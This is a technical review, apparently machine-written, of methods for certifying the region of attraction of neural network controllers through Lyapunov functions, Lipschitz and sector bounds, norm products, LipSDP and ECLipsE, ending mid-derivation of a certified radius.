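# Weight-matrix bounds for certifying the region of attraction of neural network controllers: norm products and exact activation models

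## Neural controllers, regions of attraction and what a certificate must show

A neural network controller maps the measured state of a physical system to an input, such as a torque or a steering angle, that an actuator applies. Engineers train these controllers by reinforcement learning or by imitating an older controller, and test them in simulation, which covers only the starting states they try. For a car or a power grid, they would like a proof that covers a continuous set of starting states. Ideally, the proof would cover the whole region of attraction, which is the set of all starting states from which the controlled system converges to its target state. For most nonlinear systems nobody can write that set down, so engineers instead look for a certified region, a subset of the region of attraction for which a proof of convergence exists.

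The proof must account for the network, which after training is a few matrices and vectors. An engineer can use these to compute a single gain for the whole network, a band of slopes for each neuron, or an exact description of every neuron. The choice affects how long the proof takes to find and how large a region it covers.

### The feedback loop

Time runs in steps. The state x is a list of n numbers; for a pendulum n = 2, the angle and the angular velocity. At each step the controller π computes an input u = π(x), and the physical system, which control engineers call the plant, moves to the next state x⁺:

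x⁺ = f(x, π(x))

In the simplest case the plant is linear, f(x, u) = Ax + Bu, and Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, start from there. The controller is a stack of layers. Layer i multiplies the output of the layer before it by a weight matrix Wⁱ, adds a bias vector bⁱ and applies an activation function to every entry of the result:

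wⁱ = ReLU(Wⁱwⁱ⁻¹ + bⁱ), with w⁰ = x

The ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, v), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer applies a weight matrix and bias, with no activation function, to produce u.

A state x* is an equilibrium if x* = f(x*, π(x*)), so a system placed there stays there. Shifting the coordinates puts the target at x* = 0 with π(0) = 0. Training alone does not guarantee that the target is an equilibrium. In their pendulum example, Yin and colleagues hold all biases at zero, which forces π(0) = 0. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) subtract the network's output at the target and add the input that holds the system there.

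*Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) gives a one-dimensional example of a region of attraction, the system ẋ = −x + x³. It is in continuous time, so the rate of change ẋ replaces the next state x⁺. The system has equilibria at −1, 0 and 1. From 0.99 the state decays to 0, while from 1.01 it grows without bound, so the region of attraction of 0 is the open interval (−1, 1). The region cannot be found by inspection in this way when the system has several state variables and a neural network controller.

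### The Lyapunov argument

A swinging pendulum loses mechanical energy to friction until it hangs at rest, and one can conclude this without solving the equation of motion. A Lyapunov function V generalizes this energy. It is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreases along every trajectory in the certified region. The sublevel set of V at level c is the set of all states x with V(x) ≤ c.

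Suppose V falls at every state of a bounded sublevel set other than the target itself. A trajectory that starts with V(x) ≤ c then has V(x⁺) < c or is already at the target, so the next state lies in the same sublevel set, and the same reasoning applies to the state after it. The trajectory can never leave; in the usual term, the set is invariant. For convergence it is convenient to ask for a fixed rate, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, do in their statement of the theorem:

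V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), with κ between 0 and 1

After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value. If κ = 0.1, V falls below one per cent of its starting value within 44 steps. Since V is continuous and vanishes only at the target, the state converges to the target. In Tedrake's example, V = ½x² changes at the rate −x² + x⁴, which is negative for 0 < |x| < 1. Here the argument recovers the entire region of attraction, which is unusual.

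It is tempting to check that V falls on some convenient box around the target and to declare the box certified. This is wrong, and the lecture slides *Exponential Stability & Region of Attraction* carry an explicit warning against it, with this system as the example:

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + ⅓x₁³ − x₂

The slides give a V whose rate of change is −x₁²(1 − ⅓x₁²) − x₂². Except at the origin, this is negative throughout the strip |x₁| < √3, and therefore throughout the box |x₁| ≤ 1.7, |x₂| ≤ 10. But a trajectory that starts at (1.69, 9) moves right at speed 9 and almost immediately passes x₁ = √3 ≈ 1.73. The cubic term then pushes it further out, and it never comes back. V decreases the whole time the state is in the box, but the edge of the box is not a contour of V, so the trajectory can still cross it into a region that the check did not cover.

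The remedy is to certify only a sublevel set that fits inside the box. In continuous time, the level c can be anything below the smallest value of V on the box's boundary. In discrete time, a state can jump over the boundary without landing on it. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, therefore add a larger box that contains every state reachable in one step from the first, and take c* to be the smallest value of V in the frame between the two. If a state in the inner box has V below some c < c*, the next state lies in the larger box and also has V below c*. No state in the frame has a value below c*, so the next state must be in the inner box.

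The certified sublevel set can be much smaller than the box that contains it. In Ledesma Martin and Pauli's pendulum experiments, the verified square had side 24 and area 576, but the certified region had an average area of 132 for the best of six types of Lyapunov function and between 25 and 60 for the other five. Extending the square afterwards, without retraining, raised the best average to 821. Their model of the ReLUs was exact, so the lost area was due to the contours of V, not the treatment of the network.

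Yang and colleagues certify the intersection of the box with a larger sublevel set, provided that no state in the intersection leaves the box at the next step. This recovers some of the area lost when the sublevel set must fit inside the box. Their small example has the plant x⁺ = x + 0.1u in two dimensions, the controller π(x) = −x, and V = x₁² + x₂² on the square [−1, 1]². Every step shrinks the state by a tenth, so the whole square, with area 4, is invariant, while the largest disc inside it has area 3.14. The formulation also requires V to decrease only inside the sublevel set, rather than on the whole box. Each state in the box must either have V at or above the chosen level, or have a next state that is inside the box and has a lower V. This relaxation was decisive for a six-state quadrotor, because a search during training always found violations when decrease was required on the whole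 box.

The set on which V decreases need not lie entirely within the region of attraction, because a trajectory can leave the set while V is still decreasing. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height. For this controller, the set on which V decreases is larger than any sublevel set inside the domain of interest. The paper takes this as a sign that the true region of attraction exceeds the certified one. That may well be true, but the decrease alone does not prove it.

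Close to the target, V barely changes, so a numerical solver cannot confirm that it strictly decreases. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore leave out a small neighborhood of the target, and note that the result can then show practical stability (the state ends up near the target) but not convergence to the exact point.

After these steps the certificate is an inequality about a network over a bounded set, so general network verifiers can be applied to it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a problem of this kind as a benchmark. It consists of a ReLU controller for a planar quadrotor, a small ReLU network in place of the flight dynamics, and randomly chosen rings c₁ < V(x) < c₂ on which to prove stability.

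### Lipschitz constants and sector bounds

To prove that V(x⁺) is smaller than V(x), one needs to know what π(x) can be. The crudest useful summary is a Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two inputs. A controller is L-Lipschitz if, for every x and y,

|π(x) − π(y)| ≤ L|x − y|

The Lipschitz constant L is global if the bound holds for all inputs and local if it holds on a region. For a controller with one input, the lines of slope L and −L through any point of its graph form wedges to the left and right of that point, and the graph stays inside them.

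A sector bound is a pair of slopes α ≤ β between which a function's deviation from its value at the equilibrium must lie. For a function g of one variable with g(0) = 0, Yin and colleagues write it as

(g(v) − αv)(βv − g(v)) ≥ 0

Here the graph lies between a single pair of lines, with slopes α and β, that pass through the equilibrium point. The bound is local if it holds only on an interval. ReLU and tanh both lie in the sector [0, 1] globally, but on the interval [−1, 1] tanh lies in the narrower sector [0.76, 1]. When the equilibrium is at v* instead of 0, the same inequality applies to v − v* and g(v) − g(v*).

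Lipschitz constants and sector bounds are easy to confuse because both involve slopes. A Lipschitz constant limits the slope between any two points on a function's graph, while a sector bound limits only the slope between each point and the equilibrium, so the function can still oscillate steeply. For example, −x(1 + 0.5 sin 100x) lies in the sector [−1.5, −0.5], but its Lipschitz constant on [−1, 1] is about 48.

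In one direction there is a simple link. If π is L-Lipschitz and π(0) = 0, putting y = 0 in the definition gives

|π(x)| ≤ L|x|

For a single input and output this is the sector [−L, L]. The bound limits the size of the control input but not its direction, which can make a proof impossible. Take the unstable plant x⁺ = 1.1x + u with the controller u = −0.5x. The next state is 0.6x, so the loop converges from every initial state. If we know only that |u| ≤ 0.5|x|, the next state could be anything from 0.6x to 1.6x, and no certificate is possible because the bound also allows u = 0, under which the state grows. If we know that the controller lies in the sector [−0.6, −0.4], the next state lies between 0.5x and 0.7x, and V = x² proves convergence. Conservatism is the gap between what a method can prove and what is true.

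### Activation patterns and pre-activation bounds

An exact description of a ReLU network tracks whether each ReLU is on and returns its input, or off and returns zero. This list of on and off states is the activation pattern. For a fixed pattern, every layer is a matrix product plus a constant, so the whole network is an affine function, u = Kx + k, with K and k computed from the weights and biases. Across all patterns, the network is piecewise affine. Two layers of 32 ReLUs have 2⁶⁴ combinations of on and off states, about 18 quintillion. Many of them never occur for any input, but finding out which ones do takes additional work.

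Pre-activation bounds shorten the list. They are lower and upper limits on the input to each neuron's activation function, valid for all states in a given box. A ReLU is on throughout the box if its lower limit is at least zero, and off throughout if its upper limit is at most zero. It stays undecided only if the lower limit is negative and the upper limit is positive.

The simplest way to compute the bounds is interval arithmetic. If a layer's inputs lie in a box with center c and half-widths r, the inputs to its activation functions lie in a box with center Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. Suppose a neuron receives 2x₁ − x₂ + 1. When x₁ and x₂ are within 0.1 of zero, this input lies in [0.7, 1.3], so the neuron is on. When they are only within 1 of zero, the interval is [−2, 4], so the neuron may be on or off. Applying the ReLU to both ends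 of each interval gives the input box of the next layer, and the same steps repeat through the network.

This makes the quality of the description depend on the size of the region. Yin and colleagues, whose stability theorem uses local sectors for the neurons, point out that a wider range of first-layer inputs allows a larger certified region but loosens every sector. They suggest trying a grid of ranges and keeping the one that gives the largest region.

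### Cheap summaries, exact ones and their cost

These proofs rely mainly on two kinds of optimization problem. A semidefinite program (SDP) is a convex problem whose constraints require matrices to be positive semidefinite. Its solution time tends to grow as a high power of the matrix size, which here increases with the number of neurons. A mixed-integer program requires some variables to be whole numbers, here a 0 or 1 for each undecided ReLU. In the worst case, each added 0-1 variable doubles the solution time.

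A coarse summary of the weights takes little computation but may certify only a small region, or none, as with the unstable plant above. An exact description keeps all the information about the network, but the solver may not finish. How much of the region does each method fail to certify, and how large a problem can each handle?

A method is tractable here if its solver time and memory use stay manageable as the numbers of neurons, layers and state variables grow. State variables matter separately because many verifiers cut the box into pieces, and halving every side gives 4 pieces in two dimensions but 256 in eight. Yang and colleagues report verification times of 33 seconds for a two-state pendulum, 1.1 hours for a six-state quadrotor and 8.9 hours for an eight-dimensional quadrotor problem in which the controller receives only distance-sensor readings. The networks also differ, so the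 increase can't be attributed to dimension alone, but Yang and colleagues name dimension as the remaining obstacle. Li and colleagues write that SDP and mixed-integer methods "typically scale poorly", chiefly because they make little use of graphics processors. Li and colleagues develop a competing verifier that does use them.

The acceptable computing time also depends on how often the proof has to run. Nine hours is tolerable for a controller that an engineer certifies once. Ledesma Martin and Pauli call their mixed-integer verifier inside the training loop, on average between one and nine times per controller, and cap each run at 15 minutes. For a system with two state variables and a controller with 177 parameters, whole runs, including training, took between one and six minutes on average.

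## Global Lipschitz constants from the weights: norm products and semidefinite programs

An engineer needs only the weight matrices to compute an upper bound on a controller's global Lipschitz constant. Finding the exact constant is NP-hard, so practical methods all overestimate it, by an amount that depends on how much of the network's structure they use.

### The norm product

With subscripts to number the layers, which keeps superscripts free for powers, a controller with one hidden layer is

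π(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

A small enough move from almost any state leaves the activation pattern unchanged, and the chain rule then gives the matrix of the controller's slopes, the Jacobian:

J(x) = W₂ D(x) W₁

Here D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each ReLU that is on and a 0 for each one that is off. The norm of a matrix, written ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. Several matrices in a row cannot lengthen a vector by more than the product of their separate factors, and D(x) never lengthens a vector at all. Hence

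‖J(x)‖ ≤ ‖W₂‖ ‖D(x)‖ ‖W₁‖ ≤ ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖

The line segment between two states crosses finitely many affine pieces of the controller. On each piece, the output changes by at most ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖ times the distance covered. Adding up the pieces gives the same limit for the whole segment, so ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Each further layer multiplies this bound by the norm of its weight matrix, which gives the norm product.

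Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, derive this bound from the more general rule that applying one function after another gives a Lipschitz constant no larger than the product of the two functions' constants. The rule also covers activation functions other than the ReLU, each of which contributes its own constant. Luo and colleagues correct some of the constants used in earlier papers, such as the value of 1 for the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function whose steepest slope is 1/4. In a network with three hidden layers of sigmoids, this correction makes the norm product 64 times smaller.

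### Where the looseness comes from

The norm product covers the worst case, in which the strongest directions of successive layers line up. For example, if W₁ = diag(10, 0.1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 10), each matrix has norm 10 and the norm product is 100. But the second layer reverses the first layer's scaling, so the Jacobian is D(x) and the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

The derivation also treats every ReLU as if it could be on, because it uses only the fact that D(x) has norm at most 1. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give an extreme case, y = ReLU(1000x) followed by z = ReLU(−1000y). The norm product is a million, but the true constant is 0 because y is never negative, so the second ReLU never turns on and z is always zero.

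Biases do not appear in the norm product at all, although they decide where each ReLU switches on. Consider a network with one input and two hidden neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(x + b) − ReLU(x)

Both weight matrices have norm √2, so the norm product is 2 for every b. If b = 0, the two terms cancel and the true constant is 0. If b = 1, the function is a ramp that stays at 0 up to x = −1, climbs with slope 1 until x = 0 and then stays at 1, so the true constant is 1. Kuang and colleagues prove that the gap between the norm product and the true constant grows with width. They construct networks with d hidden neurons whose norm product is of order d, while the true constant can be anything from 0 to order d depending on the biases alone. In a deep network, the norm product can overestimate in this way at every layer, and the overestimates multiply.

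All this applies only when there are at least two weight matrices with an activation function between them. For a single layer, Kuang and colleagues prove that the norm product is exact for almost every choice of weights and biases.

### Cost and choice of norm

The derivation works for any norm that measures the layers consistently. For the Euclidean norm, ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W, also called the spectral norm. For the infinity-norm, which is the largest absolute value among a vector's entries, ‖W‖ is the largest sum of absolute values along a row. For the 1-norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, ‖W‖ is the largest sum of absolute values down a column.

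For a linear controller u = 3x₁ + 4x₂, each of the three norms is the exact maximum of |u| over a different set of states. The Euclidean norm is 5, the maximum over the unit disc. The infinity-norm is 7, the maximum when each state variable lies within 1 of zero. The 1-norm is 4, the maximum when |x₁| + |x₂| is at most 1. The infinity-norm therefore suits a proof on a box, and the Euclidean norm suits one that uses a Lyapunov function with round contours. Converting a bound from one of these norms to another can loosen it by a factor that grows with the number of network inputs, n. Between the Euclidean norm and either of the others, the factor is at most √n, which is 1.41 for a pendulum with two state variables and 28 for an image with 784 pixels.

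Row and column sums take one addition per weight. The spectral norm is usually computed by power iteration, which multiplies a random vector by W and then by its transpose, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats until the growth per round settles. Each round takes two passes over the weights. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so a rigorous proof needs a small safety margin. In practice the computing time is negligible. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, computed norm products for 50 random networks with up to 50 layers of up to 50 neurons, each in under 0.1 seconds.

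### Growth with depth

Engineers often initialize a ReLU network with independent Gaussian weights of variance 2/n, where n is the layer width. For large n, a square matrix of this kind has a spectral norm near 2√2, or 2.83, so the product of the spectral norms over ten such layers is about 33,000. At n = 100, the absolute values in a typical row add up to about 11.3, so the product of the infinity-norms over ten layers is more than 30 billion.

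The true constant of such networks barely grows with depth. The variance 2/n makes up for the ReLUs, which remove half of the squared length of a vector on average, so a typical vector keeps its length from layer to layer. A matrix can stretch its worst-case vector by 2.83, but the output of one random layer has no reason to point in the worst direction of the next. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, prove that with zero biases, d inputs and L hidden layers, the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is, with high probability and up to a fixed factor,

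√(d ln(eL))

Going from one hidden layer to ten multiplies this expression by 1.8 and the norm product by about 11,600. The theory has become this sharp only recently; the upper bound in *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) still grew exponentially with depth. For nonzero biases drawn from, for example, a Gaussian distribution, Dirksen and colleagues give an upper bound that grows with the square root of the depth.

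These results concern untrained networks with random weights and very wide layers, so they do not give the Lipschitz constant of any particular controller. The zero-bias theorem needs a width of at least the order of dL⁶ ln(eL), which for ten layers means millions of neurons. The results do show that depth alone need not make a network steep, and that the exponential growth can come entirely from the bound. Kuang and colleagues collect measurements from earlier papers in which the norm product was too large by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰. The overestimate should be much smaller for a controller with two or three hidden layers, since two square layers of the kind above contribute a factor of only 8.

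### LipSDP: using the slope of the ReLU

The norm product is the same for any activation function with slopes between −1 and 1, but a ReLU's slope is never negative. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) uses this fact in a semidefinite program called LipSDP.

Take two states and write Δx for the difference between them. Let Δv be the resulting difference in the inputs to the hidden layer's activation functions, Δw the difference in their outputs, and Δu the difference in the controller's output. An activation function is slope-restricted to [α, β] if the ratio of Δwᵢ to Δvᵢ lies between α and β for every pair of inputs. This is stronger than a sector bound, which compares each input only with the equilibrium. For the ReLU and tanh, α = 0 and β = 1. Then Δwᵢ and Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ can never have opposite signs, so

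Δwᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≥ 0

Fazlyab and colleagues call this type of condition an incremental quadratic constraint because it is a quadratic inequality in the changes. The weights enter through Δv = W₁Δx and Δu = W₂Δw, which contain no biases because the subtraction cancels them.

Next, give each neuron a weight λᵢ ≥ 0, called a multiplier, and collect the multipliers in a diagonal matrix T. Adding up the constraints, with a factor of 2 for convenience, gives

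2Δwᵀ T(W₁Δx − Δw) ≥ 0

The program looks for a number ρ and multipliers T such that the following holds for all vectors Δx and Δw, including pairs that the network could never produce:

|W₂Δw|² − ρ|Δx|² + 2Δwᵀ T(W₁Δx − Δw) ≤ 0

For pairs that the network does produce, the last term is at least zero, so the first two must add up to zero or less. That means |Δu|² ≤ ρ|Δx|², and √ρ is a bound on the Lipschitz constant. In matrix form, with a semicolon to start the second row, the condition is

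[−ρI, W₁ᵀT; TW₁, W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T] ⪯ 0

where ⪯ 0 means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. The entries are linear in ρ and T, so minimizing ρ is a semidefinite program, which a solver can take to its global minimum.

For the ramp network, the inequality can be checked by hand. With both multipliers and ρ equal to 1, its left-hand side simplifies to −(Δw₁ + Δw₂ − Δx)², which is never positive. LipSDP therefore gives a bound of 1, half the norm product. It cannot go lower, because the ramp with b = 1 has slope 1 and the program does not use b. The bound is still 1 for b = 0, where the function is zero everywhere. In general, the LipSDP bound has to hold for every possible set of biases, and Kuang and colleagues show that this can loosen the bound by a factor of order d per layer here too.

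LipSDP's bound is never looser than the spectral norm product, because setting every multiplier to ‖W₂‖² satisfies the inequality with ρ = ‖W₁‖²‖W₂‖², the square of that product. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, give the corresponding multipliers for any number of layers. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) find that if one assumes only that each activation function is 1-Lipschitz and handles the layers separately, the semidefinite programs return the squared spectral norms, so the bound is no tighter than the norm product.

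Besides the biases, LipSDP also lacks information about how neurons depend on each other. Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024), in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, test it on MaxMin, which sorts two numbers and has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. MaxMin can be written with two ReLUs that receive x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, plus a direct connection from input to output. For this form LipSDP gives ρ = 2, a bound of √2 ≈ 1.41, because it constrains each neuron separately and cannot express that the two ReLUs are never on together.

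### The 2019 experiments

With more hidden layers the derivation is the same, except that the matrix has a row for every input and every hidden neuron. Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three variants. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per neuron, as above. LipSDP-Layer has one per layer, which makes it faster to solve but loosens the bound. LipSDP-Network adds multipliers for pairs of neurons and was supposed to give the tightest bound.

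On a nine-core computer with 16 GB of memory, LipSDP-Neuron took 5.2 seconds for one hidden layer of 500 neurons, 28 seconds for 1,000 and 735 seconds for 3,000. The running time grew about 140-fold when the number of neurons grew sixfold. LipSDP-Layer took 473 seconds for the 3,000-neuron network.

For deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into pieces of five layers, computed a Lipschitz bound for each piece and multiplied the bounds. On the largest network, which had 500 layers of 100 neurons, LipSDP-Neuron took about 12 minutes and LipSDP-Layer about 4.

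LipSDP-Neuron gave smaller bounds than two earlier methods, CPLip and SeqLip, on classifiers with five hidden layers trained on MNIST images of handwritten digits. CPLip's running time grows exponentially with the number of layers. SeqLip uses a greedy search that can return a value below the true Lipschitz constant, so it is unsuitable for a proof.

Their claim that LipSDP almost reached the true Lipschitz constant is less well supported. They used the norm of the product of the weight matrices as a lower bound on the true constant, but for a ReLU network it need not be one. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of its two weight matrices is 2. A bound close to that reference value could still be well above the true constant.

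### The error in the coupled version

LipSDP-Network rests on an extra constraint for each pair of neurons i and j:

(Δwᵢ − Δwⱼ)[(Δvᵢ − Δvⱼ) − (Δwᵢ − Δwⱼ)] ≥ 0

All neurons apply the same function, so at a single state the slope restriction also holds between a point that belongs to one neuron and a point that belongs to another. This motivated the constraint, but the constraint concerns changes between two states, where the restriction between neurons can fail. The published proof describes each neuron's change by a shifted copy of the activation function, which starts from that neuron's own input. It then applies a lemma that requires all the copies to be the same function, but neurons that start from different inputs have different copies.

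Two ReLUs are enough for a counterexample. The first ReLU's input moves from 0 to 1, so its output also rises by 1. The second's input rises by 1.5, from −2 to −0.5, while its output stays at zero. Subtracting the second ReLU's changes from the first's gives −0.5 for the inputs and 1 for the outputs. The left-hand side is therefore 1 × (−0.5 − 1) = −1.5, which is negative.

Both neurons of the ramp network receive the same change Δx, so Δv₁ − Δv₂ = 0. With a multiplier of ½ on the pair and none on the single neurons, the program's inequality reduces to −ρ|Δx|² ≤ 0, which holds for ρ = 0. The coupled program therefore gives a Lipschitz bound of zero for every b, which would make the function constant, although with b = 1 it climbs from 0 to 1. Because this bound is too low, it could lead an engineer to certify an unstable control loop, whereas a loose bound can only make the certified region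 smaller.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues reported the error in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020). They gave a two-ReLU counterexample much like the one above and a small tanh network that follows the cosine function to within 0.09 between −π/2 and π/2. That network's steepest slope is about 1, but the coupled program accepts an arbitrarily small bound. Their corrected theorem allows only diagonal T.

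The correction spread slowly, and Xue and colleagues built their 2022 method on a partly coupled T, in which a parameter τ sets how far apart two coupled neurons can be. They learned of the counterexample after publication and added a footnote conceding that, in general, only τ = 0 certifies the Lipschitz constant. In their experiments, the estimates had fallen by at least a factor of ten as τ increased, but these lower estimates are not certified in general. Sulehman and Mu (*Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs*, 2024), Pauli and colleagues (2024), and ul Abdeen and colleagues (2025) all point out the problem and use diagonal multipliers. Anyone who takes LipSDP from the 2019 paper or from old code should check that T is diagonal.

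### Making the program smaller

For many controllers the original program is fast enough. Two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs and a few state variables give a matrix with about 70 rows, and Fazlyab and colleagues solved the program for 500 neurons in 5 seconds. Size becomes a problem for controllers that process images, or when a training procedure has to recompute the bound many times.

Sulehman and Mu put the practical limit for semidefinite programs on ordinary computers at matrices with a few hundred rows, and they used matrices with up to 1,400 rows on a machine with 20 cores and 120 GB of memory. The 2019 experiments involved 3,000 neurons, well above both figures, so the limit evidently depends on the solver and the form of the problem. Matrix size is a limit because a standard solver's time per iteration grows with the cube of the number of rows.

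Splitting the network between layers, as Fazlyab and colleagues did, always gives a valid bound, but each split discards information about how the two sides align. Splitting after every layer gives the norm product again. Splitting between layers also doesn't help with wide layers, so Sulehman and Mu divide convolutional networks, which process images patch by patch, across their width as well. Their theorem applies to a version of the network in which every patch has its own copy of the pixels it shares with its neighbors. Converting the bound to the original input can multiply it by up to the square root of the number of patches that share a pixel.

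Xue and colleagues split the LipSDP problem into smaller pieces without changing its minimum. When T is diagonal, the LipSDP matrix has nonzero entries only within a layer and between neighboring layers. A theorem about matrices with this pattern, known as chordal sparsity, lets them replace the single large constraint with a set of small ones, each covering two neighboring layers. The method was much faster for networks with more than 20 layers, but not reliably faster for those with ten or fewer, because setting up the small constraints takes time. Sulehman and Mu add that the tests stopped at a width of 50 and that the extra equations linking the small constraints can cancel the benefit. The method is therefore a poor match for most controllers, which are shallow.

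### Bounds computed layer by layer

A different approach is to give up the exact minimum of LipSDP and compute good multipliers directly, one layer at a time. Two methods called ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Fast work in this way. ECLipsE solves a small semidefinite program for each layer, while ECLipsE-Fast uses a formula. Syed and Hu state it as a recursion. Start with M₁ = I. At each hidden layer k, compute

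Gₖ = Wₖ Mₖ⁻¹ Wₖᵀ, Λₖ = (c/‖Gₖ‖) I, Mₖ₊₁ = 2Λₖ − Λₖ Gₖ Λₖ

The last step computes G for the output layer in the same way, and the square root of its norm is the Lipschitz bound. The matrix Mₖ records which directions of a layer the earlier layers can excite strongly, which the norm product ignores. ECLipsE-Fast sets c = 1, but Syed and Hu prove that any c between 0 and 2 gives a valid bound.

For the ramp network, the recursion yields √(2/c), so ECLipsE-Fast gives 1.41, between the norm product of 2 and the LipSDP bound of 1. The bound approaches LipSDP's as c approaches 2. The best c depends on the network. Syed and Hu found that c = 1.3 improved the bound on MNIST classifiers but worsened it on deep random networks. They recommend trying several values of c and several formulas and keeping the smallest result, which is valid because every candidate is an upper bound.

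The gains over ECLipsE-Fast were modest. On four MNIST networks with 100 to 400 neurons per layer, the best formula lowered the bound by 3 to 8 per cent, for example from 18.79 to 17.32. On a random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, the bound fell from 74.57 to 67.64. The best formula for that network replaces singular values with row sums, so it was also faster.

Kuang and colleagues, two of whom developed ECLipsE, ask how much of the improvement requires a semidefinite program. For any positive α, ReLU(αv) = α ReLU(v), so one can divide a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by α and multiply its outgoing weights by α without changing the network's output. This rescaling does change the norm product, which well-chosen factors can lower and poorly chosen ones can make arbitrarily large. In the earlier example with 10 and 0.1 on the diagonals, factors of 10 and 0.1 turn both matrices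 into the identity, and the norm product drops from 100 to the true value of 1. Rescaling doesn't improve the bound for the ramp network, because its two neurons are already balanced and the looseness comes from the slopes.

On an MNIST classifier, a standard optimizer took 31 seconds, about a tenth of ECLipsE's time, to find factors that closed more than half of the gap between the norm product and the ECLipsE bound. Kuang and colleagues report that the gap almost disappears for some other networks, such as those trained with adaptive optimizers. The table lists this measurement alongside those of Sulehman and Mu for convolutional networks.

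| Network | Norm product | Tighter bound | Method and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three layers, width 100 (Kuang and colleagues) | 26.78 | 21.94 | Rescaled norm product, 31 s |
| Same network | 26.78 | 17.88 | ECLipsE, 4 min 46 s |
| MNIST, convolutional (Sulehman and Mu) | 91.31 | 65.84 | Divided LipSDP, 14 min 24 s |
| Color photographs, convolutional (Sulehman and Mu) | 373 million | 1.48 million | Divided LipSDP, 7 min 25 s |

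On the two digit classifiers, the better methods lower the bound by about a third or less, and the correction for shared pixels could cancel the gain in the third row. On the deeper network in the last row, they lower it by a factor of 250, but the result is still above a million. None of these measurements includes the true constant, so they show how much tighter one bound is than another but not how loose the best one is. All four rows also come from image classifiers, whereas a controller has far fewer inputs and is trained differently.

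Work on feedback loops has begun to adopt these methods. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) builds stability conditions on ECLipsE, on the faster formulas and on EP-LipSDP, which restates LipSDP as a problem about eigenvalues with the same optimal bound. The paper notes that ECLipsE has been nearly as tight as LipSDP in experiments.

LipSDP's bound does not depend on the biases, because it assumes that every ReLU can have any slope from 0 to 1, and a faster solver does not change this. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) instead gives each neuron its own slope limits. If the controller only receives states from a known box, pre-activation bounds can fix some slopes at exactly 0 or 1. Those bounds depend on the biases, and the resulting Lipschitz constant is valid only inside the box.

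## From a Lipschitz constant to the size of the certified region

A tighter Lipschitz constant helps an engineer only if it enlarges the certified region or reduces the computation the proof needs. How much it helps depends on the plant and on how the proof uses the constant.

### The zero controller

In the earlier example x⁺ = 1.1x + u, a gain bound could not certify the loop because it also allows u = 0. The same holds for every plant that diverges without control, even if L is the exact Lipschitz constant. If the plant is already stable, the certified region cannot extend beyond the plant's region of attraction without control.

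The remedy is to split the controller into a linear part and a remainder:

π(x) = Kx + r(x)

The matrix K is a linear controller that stabilizes the plant near the target, and the Lipschitz bound applies only to r. Setting r to zero now leaves a working controller. An engineer can build the controller this way from the start, using the network only to correct Kx. For an existing network, the remainder is r(x) = π(x) − Kx, and its Lipschitz constant is small if the network is nearly linear.

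Bounds on that remainder computed from the weights can be too loose to prove stability, even when the controller is linear. For example, the controller u = −0.5x can be written with two ReLUs as ReLU(−0.5x) − ReLU(0.5x). With K = −0.5, the remainder is exactly zero. But the network's norm product is 1, and the only way to use it is to add |K|, which bounds the remainder by 1.5. LipSDP can include the term −Kx in the output and gives 0.5. In the loop x⁺ = 1.1x + u, the linear part shrinks the state to 0.6x, so the two bounds allow the next state to be as large as 2.1|x| and 1.1|x|. Both proofs fail, although the state shrinks to 0.6x at every step. No other K would make the LipSDP proof work, because the program allows both ReLUs to be off at once, which is again the zero controller, under which the state grows to 1.1x.

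### How looseness shrinks the radius

If the bound on the remainder is small enough, a short calculation gives the size of the certified region. Let the plant be

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + g(x), with |g(x)| ≤ c|x|²

where g collects the nonlinear terms. Let ρ be the norm of A + BK, the factor by which the linear loop contracts the state (not the variable ρ of LipSDP), and let b be the norm of B. Since r(0) = 0, the remainder satisfies |r(x)| ≤ L|x|. Substituting u = Kx + r(x) and adding up the norms gives

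|x⁺| ≤ ρ|x| + bL|x| + c|x|² = (ρ + bL + c|x|)|x|

The state moves closer to the target whenever the factor in brackets is below 1, that is, whenever

|x| < (1 − ρ − bL)/c

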